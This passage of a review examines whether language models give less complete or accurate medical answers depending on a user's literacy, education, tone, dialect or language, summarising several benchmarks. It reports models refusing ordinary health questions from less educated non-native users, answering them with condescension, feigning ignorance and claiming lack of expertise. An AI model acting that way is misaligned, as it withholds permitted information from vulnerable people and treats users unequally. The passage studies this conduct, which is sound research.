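On the 230 checked answers, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same score as the human annotators 82% of the time for information loss, 83% for completeness and 73% for actionability, and it was almost never off by more than one point. This is much better than the near-chance performance DeLucia and colleagues found when models judged completeness. MIRA's checklist for each question probably makes the task easier.

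Even a good scorer can distort a gap as small as the 0.117-point literacy gap. On information loss, GPT-5.4-mini scored answers from GPT-5.4 0.04 points more leniently than the annotators did, and answers from the other models 0.17 points more leniently. There is no sign that it favoured its own model family, but the 0.13-point difference in leniency is larger than the entire literacy gap. Only 27 of the checked answers came from GPT-5.4, so this difference may be chance. Xu and colleagues compared the scorer with the annotators by model. To check their main finding, they would need to compare them by literacy signal, ideally by having clinicians score a few hundred matched pairs without seeing the questions.

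The statistics probably make the gap look more certain than it is. The 4,320 prompts come from only 60 questions, and the different formats and framings mostly just add an opening to the same sentence. If a few low-literacy rewordings happened to be vague, each would lower the scores on many prompts. All five models answered the same rewordings, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

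### What the real posts add

Xu and colleagues also collected 300 real posts asking for medical help, half from Reddit and half from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They averaged each model's scores in each language, which gave ten data points, and compared the ranking with MIRA's. The rank correlation was 0.71 for information loss, 0.72 for completeness and 0.81 for actionability.

With ten points, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Llama's results alone could also account for much of this correlation. If Llama came last in both languages on both sets of prompts, and the other eight points were in random order, the expected correlation would be about 0.48.

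More importantly, the check only suggests that models that leave out a lot on MIRA also leave out a lot for real people. The researchers didn't compare posts from more and less health-literate writers, so the evidence for a literacy gap still comes from the invented prompts.

### When the user states an education level

In an older and better-known experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara told models directly about the user's education. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024. Companies had released several newer generations of models by the time the researchers presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The questions were multiple-choice and mostly not medical. A thousand came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether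 models repeat common misconceptions.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues inserted a short first-person biography before each question. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, and was told to make some of the people "very uneducated". In their examples, Dr. Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD who plays the violin. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, has had little schooling and fixes old cars. Alexei comes from a Russian village, speaks broken English and likes fishing.

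All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for the less educated users and the non-native speakers. These biographies differ in many ways besides education, so the researchers also wrote pairs with the same hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

| Model and test | No biography | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
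|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

The effect appeared mostly in Claude. Its accuracy was about 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, but on science it was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one. GPT-4 showed no significant change. Llama did worse on science when given any biography, and worst for the less educated Iranian, but it also did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text itself seems to have lowered Llama's accuracy,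 whoever the user was.

Claude also refused more often, declining 10.9% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither trait was enough by itself, as the rates were 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners. Refusals counted as failures to answer correctly, so Claude's lower accuracy partly reflects information it withheld. In one refusal of a health question, Claude wouldn't tell a less educated user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and remarked that the question had nothing to do with fishing or old cars. It answered the same question correctly when there was no biography.

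The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Some of this may be confusion about roles. When one such user asked about investing, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", which reads as if it were playing the man in the biography. It may have feigned ignorance to stay in character rather than because it judged that the user couldn't handle the answer, though a patient would be no better informed either way.

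Patients rarely introduce themselves this way. The closest everyday equivalent is a memory feature, which stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations.

### Whether later tests agree

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports a similar experiment, run in June 2024, that found no effect. Six models, including Claude 3 Opus, answered 750 reasoning tasks with biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users. Accuracy was 0.1 percentage points higher with the "very uneducated" biographies.

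The results conflict less than they seem to. With all six models combined, the data probably rule out an average gap much above two points. But 750 tasks are too few to reliably detect a gap that small in any single model. If Claude got about 80% of them right, the test would miss a 2.4-point gap roughly four times in five. Vaugrante and colleagues also removed flawed and ambiguous tasks, which may have left fewer questions on which a biography could change the answer. And they varied only education, while Claude's performance fell most when the user was both less educated and foreign.

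In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test for health information. Before each question, they placed one line describing the user, for example as a researcher for an advanced reading level or a "young student" for the lowest. One of their datasets was PubMedQA, in which models answer biomedical research questions with yes, no or maybe. The table shows accuracy in percent.

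| Model | No description | Advanced reader | Middle level | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 44.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |

The oldest model scored about ten points lower for the least able readers than for advanced readers, while the newer two scored only slightly lower or the same. But on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5% for the lowest level and 53.8% for the advanced level. It also scored about 12 points lower on PubMedQA when the description suggested that the user believed things without checking. All of these tests included an instruction to be objective and accurate, which had reduced the effect of user descriptions in an earlier trial.

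Akpinar and colleagues looked at 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, often in reply to a question it had answered correctly without the description. For example, when a retiree interested in Salvation Army history asked about leg strength in Parkinson's disease, the model replied that it lacked the expertise. In 35 cases the model answered as if it were the user, as Claude 3 Opus seems to have done with the villager.

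None of these studies repeats the biography experiment with models from 2026. MIRA comes closest, and in its matched pairs no model fully refused one version of a question while answering the other. So current models probably don't refuse ordinary health questions from less literate users. It is still unknown whether a stored biography would still lead to refusals.

### How a model could learn to match the user's level

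An early experiment by Perez and colleagues found less accurate answers for "uneducated" users. The simplest explanation is imitation. A language model first learns to continue text, and in its training text a textbook question usually comes with a textbook answer, while a casual forum post gets a casual reply. *AI Deception*, a survey from 2023, explains the result this way.

Companies then train chatbots on people's preferences, which could strengthen this tendency. Raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so if raters like short answers to casual questions and detailed answers to technical ones, the chatbot will learn both preferences.

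Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the short answer to a casually worded question. In the standard model of such choices, the short answer's reward is higher by:

ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41

Training balances reward against staying close to the original model, and a setting called β controls the balance. At the ideal solution:

new odds of a short answer = old odds × e^(0.41 ÷ β)

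If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.2, the new odds are about 7.6 to 1 in favor of the short answer. The chatbot then gives the short answer 88% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the long one.

Raters may also fail to notice what a short answer leaves out. Someone who doesn't know that an abnormal stool test needs a follow-up colonoscopy won't mark an answer down for omitting it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters with little expertise may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and that training may teach a model to withhold information when it might mislead the user.

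*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that models match their users, although it covers writing tasks rather than medical questions. The researchers rewrote real prompts to vary the quality of the English and tested 34 open models on 190,911 versions. The models mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality but not its spelling mistakes, and the least fluent prompts got lower-quality answers. These results fit both explanations, which researchers could tell apart by running the same prompts on one model before and after preference training.

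Some matching of answers to the user's writing style is deliberate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how chatbots use stored memories, includes a sample instruction to adapt the model's "tone and level of detail" to the user's known communication style. Matching tone is harmless, but a model that also matches the level of detail gives less information to someone who writes simply, even if nobody intended that.

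Two 2026 studies, neither of which measured the effect of education, leave it unclear whether personalisation makes answers less accurate in general. In *When Personalization Misleads*, a simulation from January, small models acting as students learned facts from larger models acting as teachers. The students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teachers used the student's personal history. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, a test of nine models, found that accuracy on philosophy questions fell by about 14 points when users stated an opinion, and only slightly more (15 points) when the model also had personal context.

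### Simplifying without leaving things out

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, a 2026 case study on diabetes, describes a tool that looks up information in trusted medical sources and explains it in simple words. In 45 of 49 responses, people said they would use it again. This doesn't show that the explanations were complete. Verlinde and colleagues' review found that patients can be satisfied with a doctor who tells them less.

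*RephQA*, a 2025 benchmark of 533 public-health questions, includes experiments that train a model by rewarding readable answers. The answers became easier to read but often less accurate. In one case, the original model listed several types of cholesterol drug, including statins, fibrates and PCSK9 inhibitors. After training, it named only statins and covered the other types in a general sentence, omitting the names that someone who can't tolerate statins would most need.

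The reward encouraged this, because removing a long drug name is an easy way to make a sentence more readable. Many important facts cost nothing in readability, though. These three invented sentences give advice about a fever. The grade comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

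| Advice | Grade | Says when to act |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent fever exceeding forty-eight hours necessitates medical evaluation. | 22.9 | yes |
| See a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days. | 2.6 | yes |
| See a doctor if the fever does not go away. | 3.7 | no |

The second sentence simplifies the first. It is the easiest of the three to read and keeps the time limit. The third leaves out the time limit, which the patient needs in order to act. Researchers can't distinguish simplification from this loss of information by using a readability score alone.

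The better argument for leaving something out is length. A frightened or tired reader may lose the main point in a list of eight points and could learn more from a shorter answer. Suppose a dense answer contains 90% of the important facts and the reader understands half of them, while a short, plain answer contains 60% and the reader understands 80%. The reader takes away 45% of the facts from the dense answer and 48% from the short one. But if a plain answer contained 90% of the facts and its length cut understanding to 70%, the reader would take away 63%, more than from either of the others.

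MIRA measures the content of answers but not what readers understand, so it can't show whether simpler wording made up for the lost content. Its main score doesn't show which facts were lost, but the drop in actionability suggests that the models cut some next steps as well as some biology.

Models sometimes add information when they adapt an answer to the reader. Akpinar and colleagues found that, on general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used simpler language and more examples for the least able readers, and was almost equally accurate for them and for advanced readers (92.5% and 92.6%).

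Even a plain and complete answer may not be enough for people with very low health literacy. *DischargeBench*, a 2026 test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, uses simulated patients whose low literacy affects their behaviour as well as their wording. For example, they misread how often to take a drug and pretend to understand when they don't. A chatbot could give such a patient all the required facts and still need to check that they understood, for instance by asking when they will take the next tablet.

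## Experiments that vary tone and the patient's own way of telling the case

The MIRA questions differed in how much medicine the writer seemed to know, but patients' messages also differ in other ways. People mistype, exaggerate or play things down, and some describe their money troubles before the symptom. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have run two experiments on typing and tone, and another team used a language model to retell exam cases in patients' voices. These experiments mostly record which care or diagnosis a model chooses, so they show little about whether its explanations are complete.

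### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) started with 61 invented cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They edited every message in nine ways. Five edits were mechanical: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a small language model made the message sound uncertain, made it "colourful" (more dramatic or informal), swapped the patient's gender, or removed it. The team left out cases where gender mattered medically.

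Four models, including GPT-4 and the medical model Palmyra-Med, answered each version three times. Llama 3 8B, one of the four, then recorded whether each answer advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or using a medical resource such as a test or referral. To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed when they reran the original message.

All nine edits changed the advice about managing at home more often than a rerun did, by 7.3 percentage points on average. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes this as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but these figures count changes in both directions. The table gives the paper's figures for all changes and for changes towards managing at home, in percentage points above the rerun rate. The rest of the changes must have been towards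 more care.

| Edit | All extra changes | Towards managing at home | Towards more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
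| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

(The last column is the difference between the other two before rounding. It assumes that both are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest.)

On a simple average of the nine rows, the extra changes split almost evenly, with 3.8 points towards managing at home and 3.9 towards more care. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly and imply a net rise of about 1.8 points in self-management advice. By either calculation, the edits mainly made this advice less consistent. Typos and uncertain language may have reduced self-management advice. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they wanted to show that answers change, not that any particular edit reliably shifts them in one direction.

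There is better evidence that the edits removed advice to see a clinician. Changes from recommending a visit to not recommending one rose by 3.8 points on average, while changes in either direction rose by only 2.8, so changes towards recommending a visit must have become rarer. Among the cases with clinicians' answers to compare against, wrong failures to recommend a visit rose by 2.7 points, and these are more dangerous than unnecessary recommendations. Overall accuracy did not change, so the edits presumably corrected some mistakes too.

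Under most edits, advice about seeing a clinician also changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit for women. When the edit added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, even without edits, but more of the wrong changes to recommending home care affected women. The team found similar gaps when they removed the patient's gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

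However, the women and men in this comparison had different illnesses. If more of the women's cases were borderline, any edit would change the advice they received more often, regardless of what the model had learned about women. The group's later benchmark tests this better.

The team also edited 1,333 exam cases, which the models diagnosed either from the written text or through a conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by about seven points. The average loss was nearly the same for written cases (7.5 points) and conversations of several turns (7.6 points), although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation. The losses were also surprisingly similar across edits. On written cases, accuracy fell by 7.0 points with typos and 8.0 with capital letters, so something common to all the edited versions may have caused part of the drop.

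### The same messages in front of physicians

In 2025, MIT News reported that the group's follow-up work had found no such weakness in human clinicians. The published results, in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are more mixed. The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, each one version of a case. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience judged 2,454 of them, producing 7,356 annotations. Three physicians judged each of these, and none saw two versions of the same case. Five models answered the same three yes/no questions about home care, visits and medical resources.

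The edits were milder this time. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender, or changed the tone of messages written by patients. Colourful versions had a few extra words such as "really" and "very", and uncertain versions had words such as "maybe" and "I think".

An answer counted as correct if it matched what most of the three physicians had advised for the original message. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. When the messages used colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points. Physicians' accuracy fell by about five, from 88.1% to 83.1% on the Reddit posts and from 89.9% to 85.0% on the cancer questions.

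Part of the physicians' loss, perhaps all of it, could come from the scoring. A physician's own vote helps decide the correct answer for an original message, but three other physicians have already decided it for an edited one. Suppose each physician independently gives the right answer 87% of the time and the edit has no effect. A physician would then match the majority 88.7% of the time when their own vote counts toward it and 83.6% of the time when it doesn't, so the score would fall by about five points even if nobody reacted to the tone. GPT-4o's answers never count toward the majority, so this can't explain its loss.

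Some of GPT-4o's loss of accuracy may be reasonable, because tone can carry medical information. For example, a patient who says an arm "really" hurts could have a more serious problem. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same advice before and after the edit. The table gives the change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over the three questions.

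| | Colourful | Uncertain | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.4 | −5.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.9 | −5.9 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −14.8 | −16.2 | −9.5 | −11.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −13.7 | −13.4 | −13.9 | −15.8 |

Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points overall, and by 5.4 points in the cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change. The accuracy of its advice about visits fell most, from 94.9% to 86.8%. The physicians' row is not evidence that physicians are steadier, because the team kept only the cases where their majority answer had not changed.

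Qwen and DeepSeek lost at least nine points with every edit. They may do worse on rewritten text in general. A neutral paraphrase of each message would have tested this, but the benchmark doesn't include one. MedGemma changed little on average, but it was the least accurate model before the edits, at 74.2%. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the edits would affect the models in today's chatbots.

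### Unneeded care and missed care

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, even for the original messages, and the edits often made this worse. In one example, a person with stomach pain mentions a somewhat spicy lunch. Physicians saw no need for a test or referral, and none of the five models recommended one. When the message was edited to sound more hesitant ("possibly spicy"), all five did.

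The opposite also happened. One cancer patient reports a week of difficult, painful swallowing, and the physicians thought this needed a visit and tests. In the uncertain version, the patient mentions "some" difficulty and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then no longer recommended either the visit or the tests.

The results of the two papers are compatible, although the 2025 paper emphasises lost care and the 2026 paper emphasises unneeded care. The 2025 paper's measures of reduced care exclude changes towards more care by design, but its figures imply that there were many. An unneeded visit usually does less harm than a missed one, but it still takes up the patient's time, perhaps loses them a day's pay, and takes an appointment from someone else.

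Gourabathina and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare accuracy for cases that originally described women with accuracy for cases that originally described men, before and after swapping the gender. MedGemma's advice about visits was 8.5 points less accurate for the women's cases, and it was still 5.5 points less accurate for them after the swap, when those same cases described men. Since most of the gap remained, it seems to come mostly from the cases rather than the patient's gender, although the paper calls it a disadvantage for female patients. Most of the other gaps were not statistically significant. These results make the gender differences in the 2025 study less convincing, since they too came from comparing different patients.

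### Exam cases retold in patients' voices

Real accounts of an illness differ by much more than an added "really". In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed nearly everything except the medical facts. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, retell 1,000 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in three voices. The clinical voice reads like a doctor's case report. In the socioeconomic voice, patients talk about money and work as they describe their symptoms. In the cultural voice, they talk about family and tradition and use metaphors for their bodies. The researchers instructed the model not to use demographic labels and checked automatically whether each retelling kept every original fact.

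Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. The table shows their average accuracy and some other differences between the retellings.

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| Average length in words | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Age given as a number | 99.9% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| At least one added detail of medical relevance | 22.6% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
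| Realism, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |

The share of wrong answers rose from 36.5% in the clinical voice to an average of 46.2% in the two patient voices, an increase of 26%. All 12 models did worse with both patient voices, and ten did worst with the cultural voice. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy did not fall any less. With only 12 models, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit of size. Medical training didn't prevent the drop either, as the medical model MedGemma 4B had the second-largest.

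### The shopkeeper with dementia

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 53-year-old shopkeeper who has become rude to customers, loses track of money and can't find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which changes behaviour and language early on. The main wrong answer is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes people to see things that aren't there. The clinical version reports that the man denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease. (The twelfth model couldn't follow the instructions in other parts of the study, so the example leaves it out.)

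In the cultural version, the man says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the 11 models now chose Lewy body dementia, and only two chose Pick's disease. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom and treated the man's denial of hallucinations as evidence that he had them.

The socioeconomic version casts doubt on this explanation. In it, the man says he "ain't seeing things" and doesn't mention spirits, and the retelling ends with the full original case, including the sentence that rules out hallucinations. The models still gave the same answers as for the cultural version. Eight chose Lewy body dementia, two Pick's disease and one Huntington's disease. So the metaphor may have played no part. When the models first restated the cultural version as a clinical case, eight of them answered correctly, so they could tell from the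 man's own words that he was denying hallucinations.

### Is it the voice?

The patient retellings are more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most add a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. They are in the first person, while the clinical versions are in the third. Gemini wrote the patient retellings at a temperature of 0.90, which makes its word choice more random than the 0.25 used for the clinical versions. Any of these differences could reduce accuracy.

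Singh and colleagues tested several of them by looking at subsets of the questions:

| Questions included | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 9.6 |
| At most one relevant added detail per patient retelling (344) | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both patient retellings (299) | 8.5 |
| Both of these conditions (106) | 6.5 |
| Full original case attached to the socioeconomic retelling (84) | 6.8 |

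The loss was also about the same for shorter and longer retellings. Missing ages explain a little of it, and length and added details apparently explain very little. In the last row, the model had every sentence of the original case, so missing information can't be the reason. Those 84 cases exist because Gemini sometimes pasted the original at the end, and they aren't a random sample.

The subsets can't separate the effects of voice, temperature and the switch to the first person, because all three always changed together. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings. The missing control is a plain, first-person account of the same length, written at the same temperature.

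The study included no frontier models, and the leading models of 2026 might lose less accuracy. But model size made no clear difference among the 12 tested, and in the exam test by Xiao and colleagues, even GPT-4.1 was much less accurate for Black than for White patients when the case included a full social background. Both experiments add a lot of personal detail to an exam question, so they may partly measure the same weakness.

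Three physicians checked 100 of the retold cases and found no missing or altered facts, but no physicians tried to diagnose the patients. Doctors might also do worse with a 300-word story than with a 117-word summary, though they could ask the patient to clarify.

### Anxious patients and dialect

Tone may affect the manner of an answer more than its facts. *DischargeSim* (2025) had chatbots explain discharge instructions to simulated patients who were anxious, neutral or evasive. The anxious patients got more supportive answers, though larger models in the Qwen family reacted less to the patient's emotional style. Accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable, which agrees with MIRA, where colloquial phrasing made almost no difference to how much information people got. The MIT results concern whether the chatbot advises someone to see a doctor, which could differ between two people even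 if it explained a symptom equally well to both.

In a real consultation, how a patient talks can also affect which facts the doctor learns. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) has a setup for studying this, in which one model plays a doctor taking a history and another plays the patient. The patient's medical record stays the same while their emotional tone, education, language skills or occupation changes. If the doctor model asks a hesitant patient fewer follow-up questions, it will have less information for its diagnosis, an effect that experiments can't detect when they put the whole case in one message.

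Dialect may also lead to unequal answers. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that dialect alone can bring out covert prejudice in language models' decisions about people. The models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. The study wasn't about medicine, so it is a reason to test whether dialect affects medical advice, but it doesn't show how much worse the advice would be.

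The closest medical evidence comes from an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues that included questions about symptoms. It found that dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. But the experiment compared the advice given to different users without checking which advice was medically right, so it can't show that dialect speakers got worse care.

Singh's socioeconomic voice also contains some dialect. The shopkeeper says "I don't have no fever", a double negative that is standard in several English dialects. A model that took it literally would record a fever. But the shopkeeper also talks about his son, the cost of seeing a doctor and his fear of losing the shop, so the wrong diagnosis he received can't be attributed to grammar.

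### Whether imitated speech represents real patients

The MIT researchers used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety. These changes only loosely resemble how such patients write. Someone with limited English is likely to choose different words and build sentences differently, which extra spaces don't imitate. The colourful version of one Reddit post reads "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", which few people of any background would write. Some of the models' errors may be due to such odd text.

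The cultural voice in Singh's study doesn't belong to any particular culture. In this voice, the shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". Physicians rated it the least realistic of the three voices, though they agreed poorly on the scores, and no linguists or community members reviewed it. Singh and colleagues warn of caricature and don't claim that the voices represent real communities. A hospital therefore couldn't use the ten-point loss to predict how a model would perform for its Somali or Appalachian patients.

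Real patients could fare better or worse than the imitations. They might fare better because they would probably use fewer metaphors. But the shopkeeper also gives his pulse, his blood pressure and his score on a memory test, because every retelling had to keep all the facts. People describing their own illness forget things, leave out what embarrasses them and don't know which details matter. A test with fixed facts excludes those omissions by design, and they could do more damage than the style.

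Researchers could ask patients from known communities to describe their problem in writing before an appointment, then give a model that message and, separately, the doctor's summary of the same visit. Any difference in advice would combine the effects of style and missing facts, but it would be the difference those patients face. Researchers could then add the missing facts to the message, in the patient's own words, to see how much of the difference was due to style.

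## Answers in languages other than English

Most of the experiments so far changed how a patient writes in English. Patients who write in another language can get a bad answer in three ways. Suppose a 47-year-old in Chicago with no symptoms asks in Spanish about testing for bowel cancer. The chatbot could give a false answer, such as that people without symptoms never need a test. It could correctly answer that screening starts at 45 but leave out the colonoscopy that must follow an abnormal stool test. Or it could recommend a stool test every two years from the age of 50, which is the advice in Argentina and Brazil, according to *Advances in colorectal cancer screening and detection*. A doctor in Buenos Aires would consider that last answer correct, but a patient in Chicago who followed it would put off a test that US guidance already recommends.

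### Why language matters

The usual explanation is uneven training text. *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) cites surveys showing that multilingual models learn mostly from English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese text. A model can apply facts it learned in English to a question in Swahili, but only if it was trained on enough Swahili to recognise the medical terms and use them properly in its reply.

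Some languages also have less medical information to learn from. *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* found that Romanian websites on autism were less complete than English ones. Chatbots asked about one item at a time gave more accurate answers than the websites did, particularly in Romanian. A chatbot may therefore help most where local sources are limited, even if its answers are worse there than in English.

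Translation can also introduce errors, and some translation happens inside the model. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. The reasoning was in Chinese for Chinese questions and mostly in Japanese for Japanese ones. For Thai questions, all seven visible pieces of reasoning were mainly in English, even when the final answer was in Thai.

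Finally, countries give different medical advice. *Global variability in colorectal cancer screening guidelines* found that the G7 countries recommend different starting ages and tests for bowel cancer despite having the same international evidence. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, use osteoporosis as an example. US guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that has about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables in addition to bone density, sex and age.

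### False answers

*Better to Ask in English* (2023), an influential early study by Jin and colleagues, tested language models on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found that the English answers were markedly better. Bui and colleagues object that the study used translated English answers as the standard. An answer in Hindi could lose marks for differing from the English one even if it was right for India.

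Garg and Fetzer had GPT-4o-mini translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British or EU regulators have authorised, then asked seven models whether the evidence supported each claim. Across 21 languages, accuracy tended to fall as a language's grammar became more distant from that of English. It was about 97% in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian, so the models made more than three times as many errors in Persian as in English. Accuracy was also relatively low in Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Turkish, but in Portuguese it was about 98%, slightly higher than in English.

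All of these claims were true, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means that the models rejected more true claims, but it doesn't show whether they would also have accepted more false ones. The models may have scored higher in Portuguese than in English only because they agreed more readily in Portuguese. They may also have had an advantage in European languages because the EU publishes its laws in all its official languages. The models could therefore have seen the official wording of many claims in Portuguese or German, but probably not in Korean.

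Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 US-centred public-health claims, some of them false. The models got between 28% and 44% of the claims wrong, doing best on COVID-19 and worst on general health and on claims from scientific abstracts. About 63% of the true-or-false claims in the original dataset are true, so the weakest model would probably have done better by answering "true" every time. This part of the study didn't compare languages, but it suggests that the 97% for English overstates how well the models do.

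The seven models date from 2025 or earlier. *HealMed* tests several from 2026 and has a better set of questions. It contains 1,000 items in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. On the 600 or so items with fixed answers, average accuracy across 14 models was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

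The models behind those averages differed widely. The table shows how much less accurate each model was in the three languages with less digital text (Thai, Swahili and Zulu) than in the six with the most, which include English.

| Model | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.7 |
| Three medical models | 13.6 to 20.8 |
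| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.8 |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 had almost the same overall accuracy (65%), so the average score alone would not have revealed Qwen's much larger loss of accuracy. The commercial models were right at least 79% of the time in the three lower-resource languages, while none of the others exceeded 60%. A clinic that builds a Zulu chatbot on a free model could therefore give patients far worse answers than a leading commercial model would.

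Part of the English advantage may come from the tests themselves. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared 56 models on two sets of questions, one originally written in English and the other in Spanish. The gaps among well-resourced languages were notably smaller on the Spanish set. Translation may make a question less clear, or the original may have been in the models' training data, and either would favour the original language. Models did badly in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu on both sets, so translation from English can't explain those results.

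For well-resourced languages, the gap with English also depends on the model. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) compared French with English and found no overall gap for OpenAI's o3, but a gap for every other model tested. Some errors are specific to a topic. Bui and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Hu in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 underestimated the severity of depression and gave more stigmatising answers when prompted in Chinese rather than English.

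### Missing information

In the MIRA benchmark, four of five models gave fuller answers in Chinese than in English. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful check on this result because it used newer models and human scorers. The researchers asked six models 36 questions about osteonecrosis of the femoral head, in which bone in the hip joint dies, and two orthopaedic specialists scored all 432 answers.

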